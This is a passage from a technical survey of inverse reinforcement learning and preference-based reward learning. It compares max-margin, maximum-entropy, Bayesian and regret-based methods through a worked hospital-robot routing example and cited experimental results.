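max over paths y of L(y) − (ĉ · y − ĉ · y_E).

L(y) measures how far a path y departs from the teacher's, for instance by counting the places the planner visits that the teacher did not. The bracket is the learned cost of y minus that of the teacher's path. The loss is zero only if every alternative has a learned cost at least L(y) higher than the teacher's path. Training also penalises large weights.

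Each training step calls a planner to find the path that attains this maximum. It then changes the weights in proportion to the difference between that path's feature counts and the teacher's. The method works with any fast planner, so it can handle maps too large for a general-purpose optimizer.

The rewritten form of SPO+ in the previous section has the same structure. If the teacher's path is the best one and L is the true regret, the two losses are identical except for a factor of 2 in the scale of the learned costs. Ratliff and colleagues have no recorded costs from which to compute the regret, so they measure dissimilarity instead.

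Suppose route C differs from route A in two corridors and route B differs from route A in five. With a weight of 1 for minutes and v for disturbances, the margin loss is the largest of 0, 5 − v and 11 − 3v. It reaches zero at v = 5, compared with 3.5 for SPO+. Both values lead to route A, so the difference doesn't matter here. It would matter for the fourth route from the previous section, which is as good as route A. Because that route uses other corridors, training would push the learned reward to rank it below route A.

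A low margin loss guarantees behaviour close to the teacher's. Under the learned costs, the planner's path costs no more than y_E, so the bracket is not positive for that path and the loss is at least L(y). This bounds the regret only if L(y) is at least as large as the regret. If L counts corridors, route B fails this condition because its L is 5 and its regret is 6. Ratliff and colleagues let designers raise L for actions they know to be bad, so L can include what is known about the true costs.

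In one experiment, a planner learned separately from two sets of example paths over the same map. The teacher stayed on the road in one set and kept out of sight in the other. On a part of the map held out from training, the planner followed roads in the first case and took concealed routes in the second. A self-assessed score could not have been used to distinguish the two cases.

### Likelihood instead of margins

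Ziebart (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, models the expert as choosing at random, with better trajectories exponentially more likely. This suits data such as drivers' routes, which are noisy. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory τ with feature counts f_τ is

P(τ | w) = exp(w · f_τ) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f_τ) over all trajectories. Training maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is w · f_E − log Z(w), with f_E standing for the demonstrations' average feature counts. The derivative of log Z(w) is the sum of f_τ · P(τ | w), so the gradient is

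f_E − Σ_τ P(τ | w) f_τ,

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. The second term requires planning, because the learner must work out how an agent with weights w would behave. At the maximum, the gradient is zero and the feature counts match. The bound of Abbeel and Ng then applies, which explains how Ziebart can offer the same performance guarantees as earlier methods. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

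The guarantee comes from the small gradient. The likelihood itself does not weight mistakes by their cost, as two models of a nurse who has just taken route A illustrate:

| Learned penalties per minute and disturbance | P(A) | P(C) | P(B) | Expected true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.93, 3.23) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| (0.04, 0.76) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Both models give the observed route the same probability, so they have the same likelihood. But the second takes the worst route eight times as often, and its expected regret is nearly twice as large. The difference in regret disappears once a model matches the nurse's counts of minutes and disturbances, but it can persist if the recorded features leave out something that affects the true reward.

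Chen (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, describes raising the likelihood of demonstrations as equivalent to narrowing the gap in return between the expert and the learned policy. In Ziebart's model, this is the return under the learned reward, not the true one. The term log Z(w) equals the highest achievable sum of learned return and entropy, so the negative log-likelihood is the suboptimality loss from the previous section with an entropy bonus added.

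The matching guarantee also applies only to the model's random behaviour, whereas an operator would normally have the robot take the best route. Suppose that in 100 runs the nurse takes A 60 times, C 39 times and B once. The maximum-likelihood penalties are then (0.93, 3.23), as in the table's first row. The best route under these penalties is A, so the robot has no regret, while the nurse's regret averages 0.45. If the counts for A and C are swapped, the penalties are (1.65, 4.52) and the best route is C. The robot's regret is then 1, while the nurse's averages 0.66. Planning with the learned reward removes a demonstrator's occasional mistakes, but it makes the robot always take the demonstrator's most frequent choice, even when it is a mistake.

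### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps every candidate reward. It starts from a prior P(R) and updates it on the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R).

P(D | R) models the demonstrator, usually as more likely to take better actions, so evaluating it requires planning for each candidate R. Scoring one action at a time gives paths with fewer branches more probability, even if they are no better (UT Austin course slides, 2021).

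Inferring the posterior P(R | D) and choosing a policy are separate steps. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, credit this result to Ramachandran and Amir and extend it to continuous states. Planning with the average reward therefore maximises the average return. It also minimises the average regret, which is a constant minus the average return.

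Suppose the weight for minutes is 1 and the posterior gives a 60% probability to a disturbance weight of 2 and 40% to a weight of 5. Planning with the most probable weight leads to route C, which has an average regret of 0.8. The average weight is 3.2, which leads to route A, with an average regret of 0.6. Even with a correct posterior, an operator who plans with the most probable weight would choose the route with higher average regret.

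Bayesian IRL thus makes a decision loss computable by averaging over the posterior instead of using the true reward. The average's accuracy depends on the prior and the model of the demonstrator. If the nurse takes route C from habit and the model treats nurses as nearly optimal, more runs will concentrate the posterior on disturbance weights between 1.5 and 3. The computed regret of route C will approach zero, while its true regret stays at 1.

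### Yes in method, no in target

| Method | What the learner minimises | What the planner does in training | Regret under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Distance between feature counts | Finds the best policy for each guessed reward | At most the expert's regret plus ε |
| Maximum margin planning | Largest violation of a margin | Finds the path that violates its margin most | Bounded relative to the teacher only if L is at least as large as the regret |
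| Maximum entropy IRL | Negative log-likelihood of demonstrations | Computes expected feature counts | At most the expert's regret once feature counts match |
| Bayesian IRL | Average regret over the posterior, when choosing a policy | Evaluates how well each reward explains the demonstrations | Right on average if the prior and the demonstrator model are right |

There is a strong case for calling this decision-focused learning, because all four methods plan during training and none compares learned weights with true ones. The reward is a means of producing behaviour, which fits the view, listed in the McGill slides, that a reward function is a way to parameterise a class of policies. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) want to understand how people decide, and they criticise most IRL work for treating the inferred reward mainly as a mathematical step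 towards mimicking the demonstrator.

The case against is that these IRL losses are lowest for a policy that reproduces or explains the demonstrations, whereas a decision loss is lowest for the policy with the highest true return. The two targets coincide if the demonstrator is optimal, because the expert's regret in the table is then zero. In that case, IRL is decision-focused reward learning from decisions instead of recorded costs. If the demonstrator is flawed, the learner either copies the flaw or attributes it to a preference that the demonstrator does not have.

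### Planning with the wrong horizon on purpose

Even when the expert is perfect, many rewards will fit the demonstrations if there are only a few. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) analyse this problem with a decision loss, which is the value an agent loses by following the learned policy, measured under the true reward and the true discount factor γ₀. They let the learner use a smaller discount factor γ̂, which gives less weight to distant rewards.

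Their bound on the loss has two parts. One comes from estimating the reward from N demonstrated actions. It shrinks as N grows, but increases with γ̂, because more policies can be optimal when the future counts for more, and a larger set of policies is easier to overfit. The other part is the price of planning with the wrong discount factor,

(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)) · R_max,

where R_max is the largest reward per step. It falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The best γ̂ should therefore lie somewhere below γ₀.

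The bound explains the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the second part alone is 90 R_max, and no policy can lose more than 100 R_max.

The experiments are more informative. Xu and colleagues tested a linear-programming method and maximum entropy IRL on two gridworlds and two worlds in which rewards depend on nearby objects, with ten random environments for each and a true discount factor of γ₀ = 0.99. In all four tasks, and for every amount of data, the best discount factor was below the true one. To find it without the true reward, they trained on 80% of the demonstrated actions with 20 different discount factors and kept the one that best predicted the remaining 20%. The resulting policies were almost as close to the expert's as those of an "oracle" that chose the discount factor by checking every state.

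But in their experiments, Xu and colleagues counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's, rather than measuring the loss in the theorem. A harmless difference therefore counts as much as a disastrous one. The results are good evidence that a shorter horizon helps a learner imitate an optimal expert, and indirect evidence that it lowers regret.

### Hedging across rewards

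In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) argue that IRL puts too much weight on fitting the data. They call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy has a higher return under it than every unacceptable one. A reward that fits the demonstrations best may fail this condition, and a reward under which the expert is only nearly optimal may meet it.

Their method therefore keeps every reward under which the expert's return is within some tolerance of the best policy's. It then searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over this set. In practice, training alternates between three learners. One searches the set for a reward under which the current policy has high regret, a second policy learns to maximize that reward, and the current policy learns to reduce the difference in return between the two policies.

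Zhou and Li prove that the result is acceptable for the task if the set contains task-aligned rewards, these rewards rank good policies much as the task does, and some policy has low regret across the whole set. They expect this to be easiest in tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Users have to adjust the tolerance by looking at the results, since nobody can check which rewards are aligned.

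In two maze tasks where the agent sees only a small area ahead, the method learned good policies from ten demonstrations with less practice than GAIL, a standard method that trains a classifier to tell the learner's actions from the expert's and uses it as a reward. With a single demonstration, it needed much less practice than the baseline it was built on. It also did better when the demonstrations came from one maze and the agent trained in others with a different layout. On four simulated walking and running tasks with prerecorded data, adding it to an existing method raised the average score on three and left the fourth unchanged. The largest gain, from 80.8 to 92.9, is uncertain because the existing method's scores varied by 17.6 over only four runs.

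These demonstrations came from experts with high returns, so the results apply to scarce data and changed surroundings, not to flawed experts. Hedging would not have corrected the nurse's habit. If the nurse always takes route C and the tolerance is 1.5, the set contains every disturbance weight from 0.75 to 4.5, including the true weight of 4. The largest regret over this range is 1.5 for route C, 3.75 for route A and 7.5 for route B, so the robot would still choose C.

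### Good doctors who look careless

A demonstrator's sound decisions can also look like mistakes when the data set omits information the demonstrator used. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who always give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data set leaves out blood pressure, an analyst using conventional IRL may conclude that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

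The example also shows why matching actions differs from minimising regret. Suppose that giving B to a patient with low blood pressure does 10 units of harm, while giving A to any other patient does 1 unit. A planner without blood pressure readings should give everyone A, for an average harm of 0.75, compared with 2.5 for B. A reward fitted to the recorded actions favours B, because doctors chose B three times as often as A.

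Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing if the experts were nearly optimal, but they do not try to recover it. They first fit an ordinary reward to the records and freeze it. They then add a separate adjustment for each trajectory, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments as small as possible. The average size of the adjustments is their measure of the missing information.

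The measure gave sensible values when the researchers controlled what information was hidden. In a navigation task, it was 1.2 with one hidden yes-or-no fact, 1.1 when one hidden fact governed two decisions, and 2.7 with two independent hidden facts. In a simulation of cancer treatment, hiding more of the patient's state raised it from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65.

They also applied the method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both, or neither.

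| Data available to the learner | Actions matched by conventional IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The rise in matched actions is weak evidence by itself, since a separate adjustment for each patient's stay could in principle encode everything the clinicians did. The sizes of the adjustments are better evidence, because they barely change when the learner gets uninformative measurements and fall by more than half when it gets the useful ones. But even with all the recorded measurements, conventional IRL fails to match more than a third of the actions. Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians had good reasons that the records omit, but the method cannot distinguish this from clinicians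 making many mistakes.

### Learning how people err from known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone generally cannot reveal both a person's reward and the way the person falls short of it, so one of the two has to come from another source. Assuming that people are noisily optimal works only for some people. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a result by Skalse and Abate that the usual exponential model leads to the right policies only if the demonstrator takes the optimal action more often than any other. The nurse who took route C in 60 of 100 runs violates this condition.

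Supervised Reward Inference avoids the assumption by using training tasks in which the true reward is known. For each task, the learner gets examples of someone's behaviour and the true reward in a sample of states. A neural network learns to predict the rewards from the behaviour, then does the same for new behaviour whose reward is hidden. The behaviour can be a gesture or a consistent mistake, and need not be an attempt at the task.

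In one test, a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a goal after seeing only gestures towards that goal. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means the object is always at the goal, the method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on the true reward. GAIL and two other imitation methods scored about zero, as expected, because copying a gesture does not move an object. In a simpler reaching task, where every demonstration circled a wrong position, the method scored 0.93. The imitation methods scored between −0.93 and −1.81, which means they ended up further from the goal than they started. They had no access to the known rewards, so the comparison reflects the value of that extra information as well as the algorithm.

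Supervised Reward Inference trains a network to minimise squared error in the predicted rewards, without planning or comparing behaviour. It therefore fails two of the tests that classical IRL passes, but it still works with demonstrators who would mislead classical IRL. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions approach the average reward under the posterior, which is the right reward to plan with.

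When the network had limited capacity, training it to minimise prediction error caused the problem that decision-focused learning is meant to prevent. In the object-moving task, the true reward included a large bonus for success. Schwarzer and colleagues found that the network often used its capacity to predict this bonus rather than the smaller rewards that guide the arm towards grasping the object. They also found that if the sampled states left out regions that a policy might later explore, the policy could exploit errors in the predicted reward there. A decision loss could be computed because the training tasks' rewards are known, and it would penalise both errors by how much they reduce the return.

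## Can people's judgments of regret replace the true reward?

People can often judge behaviour that they could not demonstrate. Many methods therefore ask a person which of two segments (short stretches of states and actions) they prefer, then fit a reward model that makes the person's answers likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, usually starts this way.

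A decision loss requires the regret of a decision under the true reward, and nobody can compute that regret. If people answer preference queries by comparing regrets, their answers carry information about it.

### Two models of a preference

Fitting a reward to answers requires a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person with reward function R prefers segment σ₁ to segment σ₂. The usual formula compares the rewards summed within each segment:

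P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(sum of R over σ₁ − sum of R over σ₂),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed comparing regrets instead:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)),

regret(σ) = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].

V*(s) is again the best return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a there. The difference A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one, so a segment's regret is minus the sum of its optimal advantages.

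If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [sum of R over σ + V*(end)].

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until an agent reaches a goal. Two segments, each two steps long, start 5 steps from the goal. One ends 3 steps away and the other ends 7 steps away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time.

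The two models agree when both segments are complete runs from the same starting point and all outcomes are certain, as with the three hospital routes. They differ for unfinished runs and when luck plays a part. A winning lottery ticket brings a high reward, but buying it may still have been a bad decision, and regret as defined here measures the decision.

### What the answers can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. Suppose a person compares every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often, and their answers always follow the model. Any reward function that best fits those answers then has the same optimal policies as the person's own. The proof relies on a segment having zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the highest-ranked segments reveal every optimal action in every state. The result holds whether or not the person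 makes random errors.

The theorem guarantees a reward that is decision-equivalent to the true one in the given environment, which is enough for choosing a policy there. Comparisons also have one advantage over perfect demonstrations, because they reveal ties. A demonstration of one optimal action leaves open whether another would have been just as good.

The summed-reward model fails the same test in three settings:

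- **Answers without errors.** Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning r and losing 10. The gamble is the better choice if r is 11, and the safe option is better if r is 9. A person who compares sums ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing third in both cases, so the answers cannot reveal which action is optimal.
- **Tasks that can end sooner or later.** Adding a constant to every reward changes both sums equally and leaves the predicted answers unchanged. But if the reward per step changes from −1 to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.
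- **Segments of a single step.** The discount factor has no effect on a sum with one term, so the answers contain no information about it, even though it can change which policy is best.

Random errors can help in the first setting, because how often a person prefers one segment over the other shows how far apart the sums are. This requires the errors to follow the logistic formula, an assumption Knox and colleagues would rather not depend on.

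### Delivery vans and sheep

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online to find out which model describes people better, and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers excluded 58 people based on their answers to a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers comparing pairs of segments, with each segment typically three moves long.

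| Preference model | Average loss in predicting answers |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Separate fitted weights for start value, summed reward and end value | 0.55 |

The regret model predicted the answers better than summed reward did, but it was not exactly right. In the last model, the fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, compared with −1, 1 and 1 for regret. People weighted the end state almost as much as the regret model assumes, but the start state only about half as much.

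The researchers then learned rewards from the answers, planned with them, and scored the resulting policies by the game's true reward. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. The comparison was generous to the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random actions.

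They also tested each model in 100 random grids, using simulated answers that followed that model exactly. With 300 answers per grid, the regret model reached near-optimal performance in 97 grids and the summed-reward model in 86. So regret judgments would be more useful even if people could reliably give either kind.

The study is good evidence about how people compare short segments when they know the reward. But the researchers chose the reward and taught it to the participants as amounts of money, so the results don't show that the method would recover a value that a person has never put into numbers, such as a nurse's concern for sleeping patients.

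### Why the self-assessed score does not return

To learn a reward R̂ with the regret model, a learner repeats four steps:

1. Compute the optimal values V* and Q* under the current R̂.
2. Use them to calculate the regret of both segments in each query.
3. Convert the difference in regret into a predicted probability for the person's answer.
4. Change R̂ so that the actual answers become more likely.

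The first two steps resemble the self-assessed regret, which was always zero because the learner's own planner had chosen the policy. But the segments in a preference query can come from any source, so their regret under R̂ can be nonzero. More importantly, the person's answer doesn't depend on R̂.

Suppose a nurse compares route A with route C. The loss for one answer, shown in the table, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learned weights assign to that answer.

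| Learned weights | Self-assessed regret | Predicted probability of preferring A | Loss if the nurse prefers A | Loss if the nurse prefers C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| (1, 9) | 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.00 |
| (1, 2.9) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The nurse's answer removes the circularity. Two hospitals with opposite priorities now have different training objectives, and all-zero weights no longer get a perfect score.

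The loss still isn't a decision loss, because it scores predicted answers instead of the policy that the reward leads to. If the nurse prefers A once, the weights (1, 9) fit better than the true weights (1, 4). Many answers can correct this if the nurse sometimes errs. If the nurse prefers A 73% of the time, for example, the average loss is 0.58 for (1, 4) and 1.62 for (1, 9). If the nurse always prefers A, raising the disturbance weight keeps lowering the loss. The robot would then choose the right route, but the regret of route C would remain unknown, as with ratings used only for their order. Unlike the ranking of decisions by regret, the amount of regret inferred from preferences depends on the assumed pattern of errors.

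The first step also takes a lot of computation, because R̂ changes throughout training and each change requires new planning. Knox and colleagues avoid this by preparing a library of policies with their feature counts from every state. They approximate V* with the highest value that any policy in the library achieves under the current weights. For the delivery game, they built the library from 70 randomly generated reward functions and removed any policy that was optimal under the true reward. The approximation assumes that reward is linear in known features, and the game had only six.

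### Judges with mistaken beliefs

To compare regrets, a person must know, at least roughly, what the best behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible for people with less expertise. They designed the delivery game to make bad moves easy to spot but optimal ones hard to find, so the regret model did well under somewhat unfavourable conditions.

Mistaken beliefs about the environment are a bigger problem than imprecise judgments. In the example with −1 per step, suppose a person wrongly believes that a shortcut leads in one step from the state 7 steps from the goal to the goal itself. The person then thinks that the goal is only 3 steps from the start, so moving away from the goal appears to have a regret of 0, and moving towards it a regret of 2. If a learner uses a model without the shortcut and treats the person's judgments as based on the same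 model, it can fit the person's answer only by adding a false reward near the imagined shortcut.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe this as mixing up goals and beliefs. They propose that people compare the bootstrapped return, the summed reward plus V(end), where V is the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow. The learner fits R and V together and doesn't require V to be correct. In the example, the imagined shortcut would raise V at the end of the segment and leave R unchanged. If two segments end in the same state, their V terms cancel, so only R can explain the person's answer.

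They tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons of three-step segments to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing segments that ended in the same state made learning faster.

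The method works only if people compare bootstrapped returns. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people compare regrets calculated from false beliefs, none of the three preference models is guaranteed to recover their goals. *SP3O* (2026) weakens the requirement differently, since its model assumes that the person understands what happens under the policy being judged but doesn't require them to know the optimal one.

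### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most RLHF systems assume that people compare segments by summed reward, yet these systems often work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The summed-reward and regret models of preference both add up some function over the steps of each segment. If people compare regrets, the function that fits their answers is the optimal advantage A*, even if the developer calls it a reward.

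Using the exact A* as a reward does not change which actions are best. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and no action has more, so an agent that maximises total advantage takes the best action each time. In the example with −1 per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2. This reward is easier to learn from than the original because each step's reward already reflects its long-term consequences.

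However, a learned advantage will contain errors, and adding a constant to it doesn't affect how well it fits the answers. Suppose the learned values are 1.1 too high. A step towards the goal then earns 1.1 and a step away earns −0.9. An agent that treats these values as rewards gains 0.2 each time it steps forward and back, so it can collect unlimited reward by repeating this and never reaching the goal. If the values are too low, the agent may instead end the task as quickly as possible, even by failing. An agent that takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state avoids both problems, because adding the same constant to every action doesn't change which one is highest.

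The two ways of using the learned advantage gave different results in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best total available from a loop correctly predicted which would do better. Knox and colleagues reduced the error by adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 at every step after that point. This moved the highest advantage in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the bias entirely.

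The same reasoning changes how we interpret chatbot training. Developers commonly learn a reward for single replies and ignore how each reply affects later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, since conversations continue. But if the function is an optimal advantage, choosing the reply it scores highest is correct for any discount factor.

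### Learning a policy without a reward model

If preferences reveal advantages, a learner may not need a reward model at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from an agent that maximises its return plus α times the entropy of its choices. For such an agent, the optimal advantage and the optimal policy π* determine each other:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s).

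They substitute this into the regret model. Each segment gets the score

S(σ) = Σ_t γ^t α log π(a_t | s_t),

and training minimises

−log [e^S(preferred) / (e^S(preferred) + e^S(rejected))].

The loss contains only the policy, so training needs neither a planner nor estimates of V*. In the hospital, each route is a single action. With α = 1, the predicted probability that the nurse prefers A to C is π(A)/(π(A) + π(C)). If the nurse prefers A 73% of the time, the fitted policy takes A about 2.7 times as often as C.

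Hejna and colleagues prove that this method recovers the optimal policy if people follow the regret model and comparisons are unlimited. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has tried. The method therefore gives less weight to the rejected segment's score, which steers it towards policies close to the recorded actions.

They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two segments and direct readings of the robot's state, it outperformed earlier methods on five of the six. When the robot learned from camera images, it did about as well on most tasks as the main competitor, which learned a reward first, took 1.6 times as long to train and used over four times as many parameters. But the preferences in these tests came from regrets estimated with a fully trained agent, so they matched the method's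 assumption.

The results with human answers were mixed. The method outscored the reward-learning competitor on one set of simulated hopping data (109.1 to 88.6) but scored lower on one set of walking data (48.3 to 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences didn't follow regret, because one person gave them using rules planned in advance. Each set had only 100 or 500 human answers, and a separate model trained on them supplied further labels.

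*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticises this approach for treating recorded behaviour as if it came from an optimal policy. If a segment turns out badly because a poor policy produced it, the learner may attribute the result to chance in the environment. The proposed remedy is to record which policy produced each segment.

Contrastive preference learning is closer to decision-focused learning than reward-based methods are, because it adjusts the policy directly. But its loss still measures how well it predicts people's answers, and it produces no explicit reward that operators could inspect or reuse for planning.

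### Teaching people to judge by regret

Developers can try to change people's answers to fit the preference model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game.

First, they showed each segment with either its summed reward or its regret next to it, without telling participants to use the numbers. With about 40 people in each group, both displays moved the answers significantly towards the corresponding model. This shows that people's answers can be influenced, but the method isn't practical because calculating the numbers requires the true reward.

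Second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and then hid the numbers. With 10 people per group, both kinds of training had a significant effect on people's answers in the same game. The rewards learned from regret-trained answers led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned from untrained people's answers. When participants moved to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, only the training in summed reward still had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. The untrained group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

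Third, they changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random tunnels, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed the question to make people consider outcomes.

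The training and question experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group, and their significance tests treated individual answers as the unit of analysis, so they are weaker evidence about people in general than the p-values suggest. All participants, including those in the spaceship experiment, had also learned the true reward of the game they judged. A nurse can learn to judge decisions instead of outcomes, but nobody can check the nurse's calculation of regret without knowing how much disturbing a patient matters.

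## Can preference queries be chosen and scored by the decisions they would change?

The methods in the previous section depend on people who can judge regret. A learner can calculate regret itself if it replaces the unknown true reward with a set of candidate rewards. For each candidate, it can find the best decision and work out how much any other decision would lose. People then only have to say which of two behaviours they prefer, and their answers rule out some candidates or make them less likely. The same calculation shows which questions are worth asking, since an answer that leaves the decision unchanged cannot lower the regret.

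### Regret across candidate rewards

Suppose the hospital robot's operators give each minute a weight of 1 and consider disturbance weights of 2, 3.5 and 9 equally likely. Each route then has three possible regrets, one for each disturbance weight.

| Route | Regret if the weight is 2 | Regret if it is 3.5 | Regret if it is 9 | Expected regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
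| B | 1 | 4.5 | 21 | 8.83 | 21 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.17 | 6 |

The expected regret is the average over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, as in Bayesian IRL. The worst-case regret is the largest of the three values and requires no probabilities. Route A has the lowest regret on both measures.

Regan and Boutilier apply the worst-case measure to policies in an MDP. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure f, so its return under a reward r is r · f. If 𝓡 is the set of rewards that are still possible, the maximum regret of f is

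MR(f) = max over rewards r in 𝓡 and policies g of (r · g − r · f).

The minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret, MR(f). If that regret is δ and 𝓡 contains the true reward, no other policy can have a true return more than δ higher, so operators can limit the loss without knowing the true reward.

Guarding against the highest possible cost gives a different and more cautious rule. Suppose only the weights 2 and 3.5 remain. Route A always costs 10, while route C costs either 9 or 10.5, so a robot that minimises its highest possible cost takes A. But A could turn out to be 1 worse than C, whereas C could be at most 0.5 worse than A. Of the three routes, C therefore has the smallest maximum regret. (Choosing at random, with C two times in three and A otherwise, would reduce it further, to 1/3.)

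To find the minimax-regret policy, Regan and Boutilier keep a short list of rewards, each with its best achievable return. They compute the policy with the smallest maximum regret on this list, then search all of 𝓡 for a reward under which that policy has higher regret. If they find one, they add it to the list and repeat. The search is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Relaxing those variables makes it faster, but the result is only a lower bound on the minimax regret. Choosing a set of questions in advance to minimise worst-case regret is harder still. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proves that merely evaluating this objective is NP-hard, even with only two options to recommend.

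Both measures compare regrets across candidates, so the candidates need a common unit. Suppose the disturbance weight is 2 with a probability of 80% and 9 with a probability of 20%. Measured in minutes, the expected regret is 0.8 for route A and 1.2 for route C, so the robot should take A. The operators could equally well count a disturbance as 1 and treat the weight of a minute as unknown. The expected regret is then 0.4 for A and 0.13 for C, so the robot should take C. Each candidate implies the same preferences in both calculations, so asking people which route they prefer can't determine which unit is right. The operators have to choose one.

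### What a question is worth

The value of a query is the expected fall in regret from asking it:

value = (lowest expected regret now) − (average, over the possible answers, of the lowest expected regret after the answer).

With the weights 2, 3.5 and 9 equally likely, the robot currently takes route A, with an expected regret of 1/3. Suppose the operators ask a nurse "A or C?" and the nurse answers without error. If the nurse answers C, the weight is 2 and the robot switches to C. If the nurse answers A, the weight is 3.5 or 9, and the robot stays with A, which is the best route under both. Either answer reduces the expected regret to zero, so the question is worth 1/3.

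The operators could also ask about the other wing, where the choice is between a 10-minute route with no disturbance and a 5-minute route with one. A nurse with a weight of 2 or 3.5 prefers the shorter route, and a nurse with a weight of 9 prefers the longer one.

| Question | Information about the weight | Fall in expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 0.92 bits | 1/3 |
| Longer or shorter route in the other wing? | 0.92 bits | 1/6 |
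| B or C? | 0 bits | 0 |

The first two questions give the same amount of information about the weight, since each separates one candidate from the other two. But if the nurse prefers the shorter route in the other wing, the robot still cannot tell 2 from 3.5, which lead to different routes here. Once the nurse has answered A to the first question, the question about the other wing would provide a full bit of information by telling 3.5 from 9, but it would be worth nothing for these three routes. *OPRIDE* (2026) likewise criticises queries that maximise information about the reward, because they may refine it in regions that are irrelevant to the optimal policy. It looks for information about the optimal policy instead.

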